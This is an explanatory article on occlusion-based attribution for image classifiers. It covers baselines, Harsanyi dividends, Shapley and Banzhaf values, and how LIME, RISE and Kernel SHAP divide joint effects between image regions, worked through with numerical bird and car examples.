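# Occlusion attribution for image classifiers, interactions between regions, and when region scores can be added

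## Masking image regions and measuring what they contribute

Occlusion attribution explains an image classifier's output by covering one part of the image, running the classifier again, and measuring how much the score for a class changes. If covering the beak with a grey square sharply lowers the score for "bird", the beak gets a high number, while a patch of sky that can be covered with little effect gets a number near zero. Repeating this across the whole image gives a map of which regions mattered to the classification. The method requires only the ability to run the classifier, not access to its internals. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 explanation methods that similarly withhold parts of the input and observe the output.

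An image classifier is a function, usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each class on a fixed list. A final step turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Attribution can use either quantity, but a good reason to measure effects on the logit is that a probability near 1 barely changes even when the logit changes a lot. For example, if there are only two classes and the logit of the other class stays at 0, masking a region that cuts the "bird" logit from 14 to 6 lowers the probability of "bird" only from 0.999999 to 0.998.

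### Regions and baselines

The unit of masking is a region, a piece of the image that is kept or hidden as a whole. Some methods use segments, irregular pieces that follow the edges of objects or areas of similar colour. Others use a square grid. A vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, already has such a grid. *Fragment-Aware Vision Transformers for Fresco-Fragment Style Classification* (2026) starts from a common version that divides an image of 224 × 224 pixels into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 pixels on a side. The choice of region affects how to read the result, because a score for a pixel and a score for a segment measure different things.

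Most classifiers compute their logits from a full grid of pixel values, so hiding a region means replacing its pixels with other content, called the baseline. *REVEX* (2024), a framework for explaining video classifiers, lists the usual choices: black, grey, the region's average colour, a blurred copy of the region, or inpainting, in which an algorithm generates new content to match the surroundings.

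Each of these methods replaces the beak with other image content instead of simply removing it, and some leave much of the beak visible. A blurred patch still depends on the original pixels, so Covert and colleagues argue that blurring does not fully remove anything; a large smooth object such as a mountain remains almost intact. Filling a segment with its own average colour has the same problem to a lesser degree. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) reports an experiment that covered more and more segments of an image and tracked how much the probability of the top class changed. Using a single colour for every segment, whether white, black, red, green, blue or pink, hid more from the classifier than using each segment's own average. The gap grew as the segments got smaller, because a small segment is closer to one uniform colour to begin with.

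Covering regions of a photograph with solid black removes information, but it also produces an off-distribution input, one unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so nobody can say in advance what score it should get. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) examined this trade-off on ResNet50, a standard network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. For each baseline, the study measured how much the logits shrank as the baseline replaced more of the image (a sign that information had been removed) and how far the altered image lay from its nearest normal neighbour in the network's internal representation (a sign that the image had become unusual). No existing baseline did well on both measures. Those that removed information efficiently also pushed images off-distribution faster, and inpainting had the same problem.

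Picard and colleagues also tested images made entirely of baseline. A classifier should not favour any class on these images, since they contain nothing to classify, but for most of the baselines ResNet50 predicted one with high confidence. Their remedy is to optimise a baseline image for each network until the activations in the layer before the output are close to zero. This improves the trade-off, but "hidden" then means something different for each network.

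### The value function

Once the regions and baseline are fixed, each choice of visible regions produces one masked image and therefore one score. For a set of regions S, the value function v(S) is the classifier's score for the class in question when only the regions in S are visible. The untouched image gives v(all), and a fully masked image gives v(none). Subtracting v(none) from every score is convenient because the fully masked image then scores zero. Chen, Lou and colleagues do this in *HarsanyiNet* (2023), a paper on networks with built-in attributions.

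This still leaves room for disagreement about what "only the regions in S are visible" means. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish three versions. Take a photograph of a bird with the beak hidden:

- With a fixed baseline, the beak becomes a grey patch and the classifier runs once.
- With a marginal average, patches from other photographs take the beak's place, whether or not they fit: a bit of lawn, a car door, someone's sleeve. The classifier runs on each composite and v(S) is the mean score.
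- With a conditional average, the replacements are only those that are plausible given what is still visible. On a finch's head these would mostly be finch beaks. In symbols, v(S) is the expected score of a random image X given that X agrees with the photograph on the regions in S.

The two averages agree in general only when the regions are statistically independent, and neighbouring parts of a photograph never are. Researchers disagree about which average to use. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum object that the conditional average confuses what the model uses with what is merely associated with it in the data. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the marginal average tests the model on combinations that never occur. Covert and colleagues prefer the conditional average because, they argue, only it is consistent with the axioms of probability, though they acknowledge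 that it is hard to compute.

If the rest of the head makes the beak easy to guess, a conditional fill puts a beak back, so the score hardly drops and the beak looks unimportant even if the classifier depends on it heavily. Covering the beak with a grey patch instead causes a large drop, which makes the beak look important. The two results can both be right, because the grey patch tests what happens when the beak turns grey, while the average over conditional fills tests how much the beak adds to what can be inferred from the rest of the image.

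An example from Sarpong and Commey shows that attributions can depend on the baseline even when the model and prediction stay the same. The model multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, so its output is 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), changing either input alone to 1 leaves the output at 0, and the two inputs receive equal credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first input already has its final value and only the second changes, so the second receives all the credit.

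### One number per region

An additive attribution gives each region one number and treats the effect of a set of regions as the sum of its members' numbers:

v(S) ≈ v(none) + the sum of the numbers of the regions in S

People who see two bright patches on a heatmap tend to assume that together the patches matter about as much as the sum of their brightnesses.

Whether that works depends on the scores. The following example uses a photograph of a bird divided into three regions: the beak (A), the eye (B) and the wing (C). The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

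| Visible regions | Score v |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A (beak) | 1 |
| B (eye) | 1 |
| C (wing) | 2 |
| A and B | 6 |
| A and C | 3 |
| B and C | 3 |
| A, B and C | 14 |

The beak alone is worth 1 and so is the eye, but the two together score 6. The simplest way to measure the surplus is the pair interaction. For two regions i and j, with some set S of other regions visible, it is

v(S+i+j) − v(S+i) − v(S+j) + v(S)

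This is how much j's presence raises the contribution of i, or equally how much i's presence raises the contribution of j. For the beak and the eye, with nothing else visible, it is 6 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 4. A negative value would suggest redundancy. For example, if either of two eyes alone raised the score by 5 and the second added nothing, the pair interaction would be 5 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −5.

Whether two regions interact, and how strongly, depends on which other regions are visible, so an interaction value is only meaningful when those regions are specified. The interaction between beak and eye is 4 on a masked background, but 14 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 10 when the wing is visible. Beak and wing do not interact on a masked background (3 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 0), but their interaction is 14 − 6 − 3 + 1 = 6 when the eye is visible.

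### Dividends and the Shapley value

The Harsanyi dividend, named after the game theorist John Harsanyi, sorts this out by giving every set of regions its own share of the score. The dividend m(S) is the part of the score that appears only when all the regions in S are visible together. To compute it, take v(S) and subtract the dividends of all the smaller sets inside S. Written out in full, as Grabisch and Tiwary (2026) give it in *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games*, this becomes an alternating sum:

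m(S) = the sum, over every subset T of S, of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

where |S| is the number of regions in S. For the bird:

- m(A) = 1, m(B) = 1, m(C) = 2
- m(AB) = 6 − 1 − 1 = 4
- m(AC) = 3 − 1 − 2 = 0
- m(BC) = 3 − 1 − 2 = 0
- m(ABC) = 14 − 6 − 3 − 3 + 1 + 1 + 2 − 0 = 6

Conversely, v(S) is the sum of the dividends of all the sets contained in S, so the value for the full image is 1 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 6 = 14. The dividends also explain why the pair interactions change. The beak and eye interact with strength 4 on their own, and when the wing is visible, the three-way dividend of 6 raises this to 10.

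Chen and colleagues interpret each dividend as a logical AND. In their example of a face detector, eye, nose and mouth together form a pattern that adds to the score, and masking any one of the three removes that addition. This interpretation is useful, but a non-zero m(ABC) does not show that the network contains a unit that detects beak, eye and wing together, because any table of scores has exactly one set of dividends. The dividend describes only how the scores behave under masking with this baseline.

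The value function is additive, meaning that v(S) is always the sum of the scores of its members taken alone, exactly when every dividend of two or more regions is zero. If all of those dividends are zero, v(S) is the sum of the single-region dividends, which are the single-region scores. Conversely, if the value function is additive, v of a pair equals the sum of its two single scores, so subtracting them leaves a dividend of zero. The same subtraction then gives zero for triples, sets of four and so on. The bird's value function is not additive because two of these dividends, for AB and ABC, are nonzero. A real image could have far more nonzero dividends than an additive map of 196 numbers can represent, since 196 patches have about 10^59 subsets.

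The joint effects can still be combined into one number per region. The best-known method is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. A region's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score when the regions are revealed one at a time, taken over all possible orders. The beak adds 1 if it comes first, 5 if it comes after the eye alone, 1 after the wing alone, and 11 if it comes last. Two of the six orders put the beak first and two put it last, so its Shapley value is (1 + 1 + 5 + 1 + 11 + 11) / 6 = 5.

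A result of Harsanyi's, which Chen and colleagues restate, gives a quicker way to calculate Shapley values. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the regions that share it. The beak therefore gets all of its own 1, half of the 4 it shares with the eye, and a third of the 6 that all three share, which is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. The eye also gets 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, and the wing gets its own 2 plus a third of the 6, which is 2 + 2 = 4.

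The Shapley values add up to 14, the score of the full image, but adding them gives the wrong score for every partly masked version of the bird. They predict 10 for the beak and eye together, where the true score is 6, and 5 for the beak alone, where the true score is 1. Splitting the credit equally discards the information about which regions depended on each other. Interaction indices keep some of that information by also assigning numbers to pairs or larger groups.

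### Two conditions

A drop in score after masking a region can be read as that region's own contribution only if two conditions hold. First, the classifier must handle masked images sensibly, so that covering a beak with a grey square changes the score because the beak is missing, not because the square is there. A systematic shift in predictions caused by the mask itself is called missingness bias. Second, the regions must contribute roughly independently, meaning that the dividends of sets of two or more regions are small compared with those of single regions.

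A classifier can meet either condition without meeting the other. No baseline, however natural, would make the bird's scores additive, and a classifier for which regions barely interact in ordinary photographs may still react badly to black squares. The two failures are easy to confuse because every term in the alternating sum, except the full image's score, is the score of a masked image. If the mask distorts those scores, the distortion can appear in the dividends and look like an interaction between regions.

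## Sliding a grey square over the image: the 2013 occlusion experiment

A network that labels a photograph "dog" may be responding to the dog, or only to the lawn and the ball that often appear with dogs. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested which of these a network responds to, and their test is the origin of occlusion attribution for convolutional networks. A convolutional network applies small learned filters at every position in an image, then applies more filters to the results, so later layers respond to larger and more complex patterns. Their network had eight layers and had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes from ImageNet's 1.3 million training images.

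Zeiler and Fergus covered part of a test photograph with a grey square and ran the network, repeating this for every position of the square. Each time they recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable class, and the activity of one feature map, which is the grid of responses that a single filter produces across the image. They chose the map in layer 5, the last convolutional layer, that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

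### Three photographs

Zeiler and Fergus show results for three images, the first of which is a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The top label stayed "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square. The probability of that class fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible.

The ball also illustrates a weakness of measuring probabilities, as Zeiler and Fergus did. The probability of one class depends on the logits of all the others. Covering the ball could lower the "tennis ball" logit and so raise the probability of "Pomeranian", even if the "Pomeranian" logit didn't change.

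In the second photograph, of a car, the strongest feature map responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In the third, which contains several objects, the strongest feature map responded to faces, but the probability of the correct class depended on a dog. Zeiler and Fergus attribute this mismatch to the classifier using many feature maps at once. The strongest feature map therefore may not show what the classification depends on, and finding that out takes an intervention such as the grey square.

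From these examples they concluded that the network locates objects and does not rely only on the broad scene. Three photographs are weak evidence for a claim about a whole network, and the paper does not report how often this held in a larger set of images.

### The same eye on five dogs

Zeiler and Fergus also used masking to test whether the network treats a part such as the left eye as the same part in different dogs. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the left eye in each. For each dog, they subtracted the features of the covered image from those of the original and kept only the signs, which record whether each feature went up or down. They then counted how many signs differed between each pair of dogs. A low count means that hiding the eye changed the features in the same directions in different dogs. They repeated this for the right eye, the nose and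 random parts of the dog.

| Part covered | Disagreement in layer 5 | Disagreement in layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, the numbers for the eyes are clearly lower than those for random parts. Zeiler and Fergus take this as a sign that the network matches up parts to some degree, although it wasn't explicitly designed to. The evidence for the nose is weaker because its range overlaps with the random one. In layer 7, the four numbers are nearly equal, which they suggest may be because the upper layers distinguish between breeds.

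Position may explain some of the gap in layer 5, where features are still tied to particular places in the image. If the left eyes of dogs facing the camera sit in roughly similar places, covering them disturbs the same features, whereas random parts are scattered. Layer 7 has no such spatial layout, and the gap almost vanishes there.

### What an occlusion score adds up

The occlusion score of a region is v(all) minus the score when that region alone is hidden. The dividends of the previous section make it possible to say exactly what this measures. The score of the full image is the sum of all dividends. Hiding the beak removes every dividend whose set includes the beak and leaves the others untouched. So

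occlusion score of region i = the sum of m(S) over every set S that includes i

For the bird, the beak's score is the sum of its own dividend (1), the dividend it shares with the eye (4), and the dividend all three regions share (6), which is 11. This matches the direct calculation, 14 − 3. The eye also gets 11, and the wing gets 2 + 6 = 8.

| Region | Score when shown alone | Shapley value | Occlusion score |
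|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Eye | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Wing | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Sum | 4 | 14 | 30 |

The occlusion scores sum to 30, more than twice the 14 to be explained. The regions' separate effects, which total 4, are counted once. The joint effect of beak and eye, also 4, appears in two of the scores, and the effect of 6 that needs all three regions appears in all three, so the total is 4 + (2 × 4) + (3 × 6) = 30. In general, occlusion counts a joint effect of k regions k times. Showing each region alone instead leaves out joint effects altogether. The two procedures also rank the regions differently, with the wing first when shown alone and last under occlusion.

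Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, reach the same result by another route. They expand the network's output as a Taylor series around the baseline, which turns it into a sum of terms that each involve some set of inputs. A term vanishes as soon as any input in its set returns to its baseline value. Adding up the terms that involve the same set gives, they prove, that set's Harsanyi dividend. They then show that fourteen attribution methods differ only in how they share out these terms. (The Taylor series requires a smooth network, which many image classifiers are not. The subtraction above works for any model.)

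Their example is a classifier for study rooms whose output is 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, where each object counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. With everything present, the output is 5. Occlusion gives the book 5, the desk 2 and the lamp 2, a total of 9. The Shapley value splits the joint effect of 2 equally among the three objects, so the book gets 3⅔ and the desk and lamp get ⅔ each, which adds up to 5.

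Deng and colleagues treat the repeated credit as a fault, because they think a faithful method should distribute each effect completely and only once. Their objection is fair when someone adds occlusion scores together or reads them as shares of the total, but each score is still correct on its own. Hiding only the beak lowers the bird's score by 11, and so does hiding only the eye. Adding these drops suggests that hiding both would lower the score by 22, but it falls by only 12, leaving the wing's 2. The excess of 10 is the pair interaction between beak and eye with the wing visible.

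### Two wheels that both score zero

Occluding one region at a time can also miss an effect entirely. Suppose a classifier gives a car a score of 5 if at least one of two wheels is visible, and 0 if neither is. Hiding the front wheel leaves the rear one visible, so the score stays at 5 and the front wheel's occlusion score is 0. The rear wheel gets 0 for the same reason. The map is blank over both wheels, even though hiding them together lowers the score from 5 to 0.

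Each wheel has a dividend of 5 and the pair has a dividend of −5, as with the redundant eyes in the previous section. Occlusion gives each wheel its own 5 and the full −5, for a score of 0. The Shapley value gives each wheel only half of the −5, for a score of 2.5. A zero on an occlusion map therefore means that the classifier can do without a region while everything else stays visible, but it may still rely heavily on what that region shares with its neighbours.

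This weakens Zeiler and Fergus's answer to their own question. One square can hide a dog's face, but a lawn usually spreads across much of the picture, so any small square leaves most of it visible. If half a lawn supports "dog" as well as a whole one, every patch of grass gets a score near zero, however much the network depends on grass. The same paper describes a feature map in layer 5 that responds to grass in the background. The experiment is good evidence that the network uses the object, but it doesn't reliably show how much the network also uses the surroundings.

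### Occlusion as an estimate of the Shapley value

Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as a Shapley estimate from a single coalition (one set of visible regions). They say the estimate is unbiased when the features inside the patch are statistically independent of those outside it.

The Shapley value averages a region's contribution over all the orders in which regions can be added, while occlusion uses only the orders in which that region comes last. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2021) describes Shapley values as a form of occlusion with a much broader set of masks.

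The claim about independence is wrong. With a fixed baseline such as a grey square, the calculation doesn't use the statistics of photographs. The bird's table of scores is therefore the same whether or not beaks and eyes are independent, and in both cases the beak has an occlusion score of 11 and a Shapley value of 5.

An input's occlusion score can differ from its Shapley value even when the inputs are independent and hidden inputs are averaged over their possible values. Suppose a model multiplies two independent coin tosses, each worth 0 or 1, and we want to explain its output of 1 when both inputs are 1. The average output is ½ with one input hidden and ¼ with both hidden. Each input's occlusion score is therefore 1 − ½ = ½. Its Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it is revealed first (½ − ¼ = ¼) and when it is revealed second (1 − ½ = ½), which is ⅜.

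If the regions are independent, the marginal and conditional averages agree, but whether occlusion matches the Shapley value depends on the model. Occlusion gives each region the full amount of every joint effect it takes part in, while the Shapley value divides each joint effect equally among the regions involved. The two therefore agree for every region only if the model is additive or its positive and negative joint effects happen to cancel.

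### The size of the square and the length of its steps

Zeiler and Fergus do not state the size of their square or its stride, the distance they moved it between runs, though both affect the map.

The score of a square that covers several regions is the sum of all dividends whose sets include at least one of those regions. A square over both wheels scores 5, which reveals the effect that hiding one wheel at a time missed. A square over the bird's beak and eye scores 12, with their joint effects counted once. A larger square's score therefore includes the interactions between the regions under it, but doesn't show how much each one contributed. A very small square has the same problem as hiding one wheel, because most of the tyre is still visible around the few hidden pixels. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for microscope images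 of tissue, warns that large masks may remove several features at once and that small ones amplify noise and give unstable estimates.

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) tried squares of 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels on a photograph of a cat and a dog, mapping the class "tiger cat". They judged 35 pixels a good trade-off between sharpness and smoothness, based on how the map looked. Some of the smoothness comes from the method, since with a 35-pixel square and a stride of one pixel, neighbouring squares share 34/35 of their area and will usually get similar scores. They also found places where hiding a region raised the "tiger cat" score, and suggest that these may mark objects of competing classes.

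The stride determines how many times the classifier must run. For a 224 × 224 pixel image and a 32 × 32 square, a stride of 32 pixels requires 49 runs, a stride of 16 requires 169, a stride of 8 requires 625, and a stride of 1 requires 37,249. According to *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which compares attribution maps with where people look, masking an image pixel by pixel can take several hours. Masking blocks of 5 × 5 or 10 × 10 pixels divides the number of runs by 25 or 100 but makes the map coarser.

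Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, average over three square sizes instead of choosing one. Their networks predict how authentic people will find an AI-generated image. They blank out squares 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide in turn around every pixel, and the pixel's score is the mean of the three drops in the prediction. This takes about 150,000 runs for one image and one network. With 60 networks it took around two hours per image, so they used all 60 on only a small sample. Averaging also hides the differences between sizes. A wheel with a similar wheel nearby could score zero for the two smaller squares and high for the largest, and you could not tell from the mean that the wheels are redundant.

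### Yardstick, rival and tool

Selvaraju and colleagues also used occlusion maps to check whether their own method, Grad-CAM, was faithful to the network. Grad-CAM builds a coarse map from gradients in the last convolutional layer. It takes one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, so it needs far less computation than occlusion. On 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation with occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for a sharper variant, against 0.168 to 0.220 for three older methods. These correlations are low, and the comparison is itself flawed, because a method that correctly highlighted both redundant wheels would score lower for doing so.

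Researchers still use occlusion as a baseline. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) applies it to classifiers of gigapixel microscope slides and measures how well each method's map ranks the relevant patches above the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Across 45 slides, occlusion averaged 0.625, a random map 0.509 and the paper's own method 0.949. Redundancy could explain this gap, since a tumour often fills many patches and hiding one leaves the others visible to the classifier, but the comparison does not isolate the cause.

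*Self-explainable Operator Learning for Discovering Spatial Patterns in Functional Data* (2026) also uses occlusion as a benchmark. It divides the input into quarters and scores each one by how much masking it increases the network's squared error, which requires knowing the correct output. Squaring the error creates interactions between quarters even when the network is additive. Suppose two quarters each contribute 1 to the output of a perfectly accurate network. Masking either one produces a squared error of 1, but masking both produces a squared error of 4 rather than the sum of 2.

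*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) uses occlusion to choose which part of an image to show the user. The method blacks out the cells of a grid one at a time, finds the cell that lowers a concept's score the most when hidden, and displays that cell with everything else black. It therefore selects a cell by removing it from a full image but shows it alone. For the bird, the selected region would be the beak or the eye, each of which lowers the score by 11 when hidden but scores only 1 when shown alone. If a concept appears equally clearly in two cells, the method might pick neither.

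Feng, Lau and Thakoor (2026), in *Where to Predict in Retinal OCT?*, avoid the grey square, which can cause errors of its own. Their classifiers detect glaucoma in cross-sectional scans of the retina. A network first turns each patch of a scan into a list of features, and the classifier uses the average of those lists. To measure a patch's effect, they drop its features, average the rest and record the change in the glaucoma logit. This keeps artificial pixels out of the network, but the features of different patches already contain information from one another, so dropping one patch's features does not remove all the information from that patch.

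In some of the maps, the classifiers appeared sensitive to areas near retinal structures, so Feng and colleagues asked whether training should concentrate on retinal tissue. The training method they used, I-JEPA, teaches a network to predict the features of hidden parts of a scan from the visible parts. Placing the hidden rectangles over the retina instead of at random improved later glaucoma classification by about one percentage point of AUC (the 0.5-to-1 scale used above). They don't present the maps as evidence of which areas the classifiers are sensitive to in general, because they selected the examples from correctly classified cases and informative scans.

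## Random masks and additive fits: LIME, RISE and Shapley values

Occlusion missed both wheels of the car because it never hid them together. LIME, RISE and Kernel SHAP address this by hiding many random combinations of regions and then reducing the scores to one number per region. They differ mainly in how much weight they give each combination, and these weights determine how a joint effect is divided among the regions.

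### LIME: a weighted linear fit

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. For an image it works like this:

1. A standard algorithm divides the photograph into segments.
2. LIME picks a random number of segments to keep, chooses that many at random and greys out the rest.
3. The classifier scores the masked image. LIME repeats steps 2 and 3 many times.
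4. Each masked image gets a weight, which is smaller the further the image is from the original.
5. LIME fits a linear model to the weighted scores, using only a limited number of segments (ten in the paper's image example).

In the form Covert and colleagues give, the fit chooses a constant b₀ and one number bᵢ per region to minimise

the sum, over the masks S, of π(S) × (v(S) − b₀ − the sum of bᵢ over the regions in S)²

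plus a penalty that keeps most of the numbers at zero. The weight π(S) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the masked image and the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.

In 2016, LIME took around ten minutes to explain one prediction by Inception, Google's image classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues show which segments of one photograph support Inception's top three classes, and report that explanations of a network's image predictions helped practitioners see when and why not to trust it. In a text example, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was 94% accurate on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. Non-experts could also use LIME to pick which of two classifiers would generalise better. These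 results show that LIME exposes gross faults, but none of them depends on whether its scores can be added.

The bird example shows how the regression handles joint effects. The bird has only three regions, so the fit can use all eight masks. With equally weighted masks and no penalty, each region's coefficient is the average score of the masks that show it minus the average score of the masks that hide it. The masks with the beak score 1, 6, 3 and 14, an average of 6. Those without it score 0, 1, 2 and 3, an average of 1.5, so the beak's coefficient is 4.5. The eye also gets 4.5, the wing gets 3.5, and the constant is −2.5.

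Game theorists call these numbers Banzhaf values. In terms of dividends, each region gets half of any effect it shares with one other region and a quarter of any effect it shares with two, so the beak's 4.5 is 1 + 4/2 + 6/4. The three regions together get only three quarters of the three-way effect, so their values add up to 12.5 instead of 14.

The regression's scores depend on how it weights the masked images. Covert and colleagues prove that it returns occlusion scores when only the full image and the images with one region hidden have weight. When only the empty image and the images with one region visible have weight, it returns the scores of the regions shown alone. A small σ therefore moves LIME's scores towards occlusion scores, and a large σ makes its weights more equal. Both σ and the mask colour affect the heatmap, but neither is displayed on it.

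### What the fit misses

The equal-weight fit predicts a score for every mask, so its errors are easy to list.

| Visible regions | Actual score | Score from the fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| beak | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| eye | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| wing | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| beak and eye | 6 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
| beak and wing | 3 | 5.5 | −2.5 |
| eye and wing | 3 | 5.5 | −2.5 |
| all | 14 | 10 | 4 |

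The squared errors add up to 38. The squared distances of the actual scores from their mean, 3.75, add up to 143.5. The fit's R², the share of the variance it explains, is therefore 1 − 38/143.5 = 73.5%.

The 26.5% of the variance that the linear model leaves unexplained is entirely due to interactions between regions. None of it is noise, as it could be in most regressions, because the classifier always returns the same score for the same masked image. If the regions contributed independently, the model would fit all eight scores exactly. R² therefore directly checks the second condition for reading occlusion scores, that regions contribute roughly independently. Calculating it takes almost no extra computation because the method has already scored the masks.

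A heatmap showing 4.5, 4.5 and 3.5 looks the same whether the fit's R² is 73.5% or 100%. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear even near the image. They suggest estimating the quality of the fit on the sampled masks and showing it to the user.

A regression with 50 coefficients can match the scores on a sample of a few dozen masks by luck, so R² should be computed on masks that were not used in the fit. Even then, a low R² can mean either that regions interact or that there were too few masks to estimate the coefficients well. R² also averages over masks, so it can be high even when the error on one image is large. In the bird example, the largest error is on the full photograph, which is the image the user wanted explained.

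### RISE: the average score when a pixel is visible

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, did without the regression. RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) defines a pixel's importance as the average score of the masked images in which that pixel is visible. With N random masks it estimates this as

(1 / (N × p)) × the sum, over the masks, of the masked image's score × the mask's value at that pixel

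where p is the average value of the masks. To make a mask, RISE switches each cell of a coarse grid on with a fixed probability, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it by a random amount. Pixels therefore fade to black without sharp edges. Petsiuk and colleagues avoided masking pixels independently because slight pixel changes can swing a classifier's score, and because the number of possible masks would be far larger.

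*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* reports that the original experiments used a 7 × 7 grid, a 50% chance of keeping each cell, and 8,000 masks for ResNet50 or 4,000 for VGG16. Such a grid has about 6 × 10^14 possible masks, so 8,000 is a tiny fraction of them.

For the bird, with all eight masks equally likely, RISE gives the beak 6, the eye 6 and the wing 5.5. A patch of sky that never affected the score would get 3.75, the average score over all masks. Each RISE score here is that average plus half the region's number from the equal-weight fit (3.75 + 4.5/2 = 6 for the beak). The two methods therefore rank regions identically, but a RISE score of zero doesn't mean that a region has no effect.

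This affects the test results in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*. On photographs of defective industrial products, RISE ranked defect pixels above their surroundings very well, with an AUC of 0.923. But only 2.1% of the total positive score in its maps fell inside the box around the defect, barely more than the 1.9% for a random map. Counting only the top 0.1% of pixels raised the share to 58.5%.

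Petsiuk and colleagues illustrate RISE with a photograph of sheep in which ResNet50 also detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. They also introduced two tests for comparing methods, which are now standard. The deletion test removes pixels from most to least important and measures the area under the class-probability curve, where lower is better. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order, and a higher area is better. Comparing maps with human-drawn boxes instead would penalise a map for correctly showing that a classifier uses the road to recognise cars.

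RISE matched or beat the other methods in their experiments, including some with access to the network's internals. A rerun in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, on up to 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, gave similar results for RISE and LIME and worse ones for occlusion:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.130 | 0.736 |
| LIME | 0.134 | 0.718 |
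| Kernel SHAP | 0.142 | 0.645 |
| Occlusion | 0.192 | 0.655 |

Both tests use only how the pixels are ranked, so they can't show whether the pixels' scores can be added. They also rely on masked images. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that the classifier may classify an oval patch revealed on a plain canvas as a balloon, so their insertion test starts from a blurred photograph.

### Kernel SHAP: the weights that give Shapley values

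Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee worked out which weights make LIME's regression return Shapley values. The answer, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), is

π(S) = (d − 1) / (C × |S| × (d − |S|))

where d is the number of regions and C is the number of sets that have the same size as S. For the empty and the full image the formula divides by zero. In practice this means that the fit must match those two scores exactly, which is why Shapley values always add up to the score of the full image (less that of the empty one). Among the other masks, those that show almost everything or almost nothing count most. With ten regions, a mask that shows one of them has 70 times the weight of a mask that shows five.

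With three regions, the six partly masked images all have the same weight. The only difference from the equal-weight fit for the bird is that this fit must give exactly 0 for the fully masked image and 14 for the full image. This raises each region's number by 0.5, to 5, 5 and 4. Matching the full image exactly makes the other predictions worse, and the squared errors over the eight masks add up to 124, compared with 38 for the equal-weight fit.

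Computing Shapley values exactly requires running the classifier on all 2^d masks of d segments, about 10^15 for 50 segments. Kernel SHAP instead fits its regression to a sample of masks. Most masks have very little weight in the regression, so it samples each mask with probability proportional to its weight (*A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*, 2022). In the ImageNet comparison above, Kernel SHAP used 50 segments and ran the classifier 1,002 times per image.

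*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of the 2017 paper, tested how well the regression works with few samples. Lundberg and Lee compared it with the older approach of averaging over randomly drawn orders, using one decision tree that depended on all of its 10 inputs and another that depended on only 3 of 100. The regression gave much more accurate Shapley values for both trees. They also found that replacing LIME's weights with the Shapley weights significantly changed how the regression distributed non-linear effects.

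The bird makes the same point. All the rows below come from one table of scores and one regression formula, with different weights.

| Masks that count | Beak | Eye | Wing | Each region's share of a pair's effect | Each region's share of a three-way effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty image and single regions | 1 | 1 | 2 | none | none |
| All, equally | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | half | a quarter |
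| All, with Shapley weights | 5 | 5 | 4 | half | a third |
| Full image and one region hidden | 11 | 11 | 8 | all | all |

If the bird's score were additive, all four rows would be identical. Interactions between regions may also explain some of the disagreement between attribution methods in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues, who tested six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

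### What averaging cures

Kernel SHAP and the equal-weight fit both give each of the car's wheels a score of 2.5, whereas occlusion gave each wheel 0. The scores differ because some masks hide the rear wheel, and in those the front wheel makes a difference of 5.

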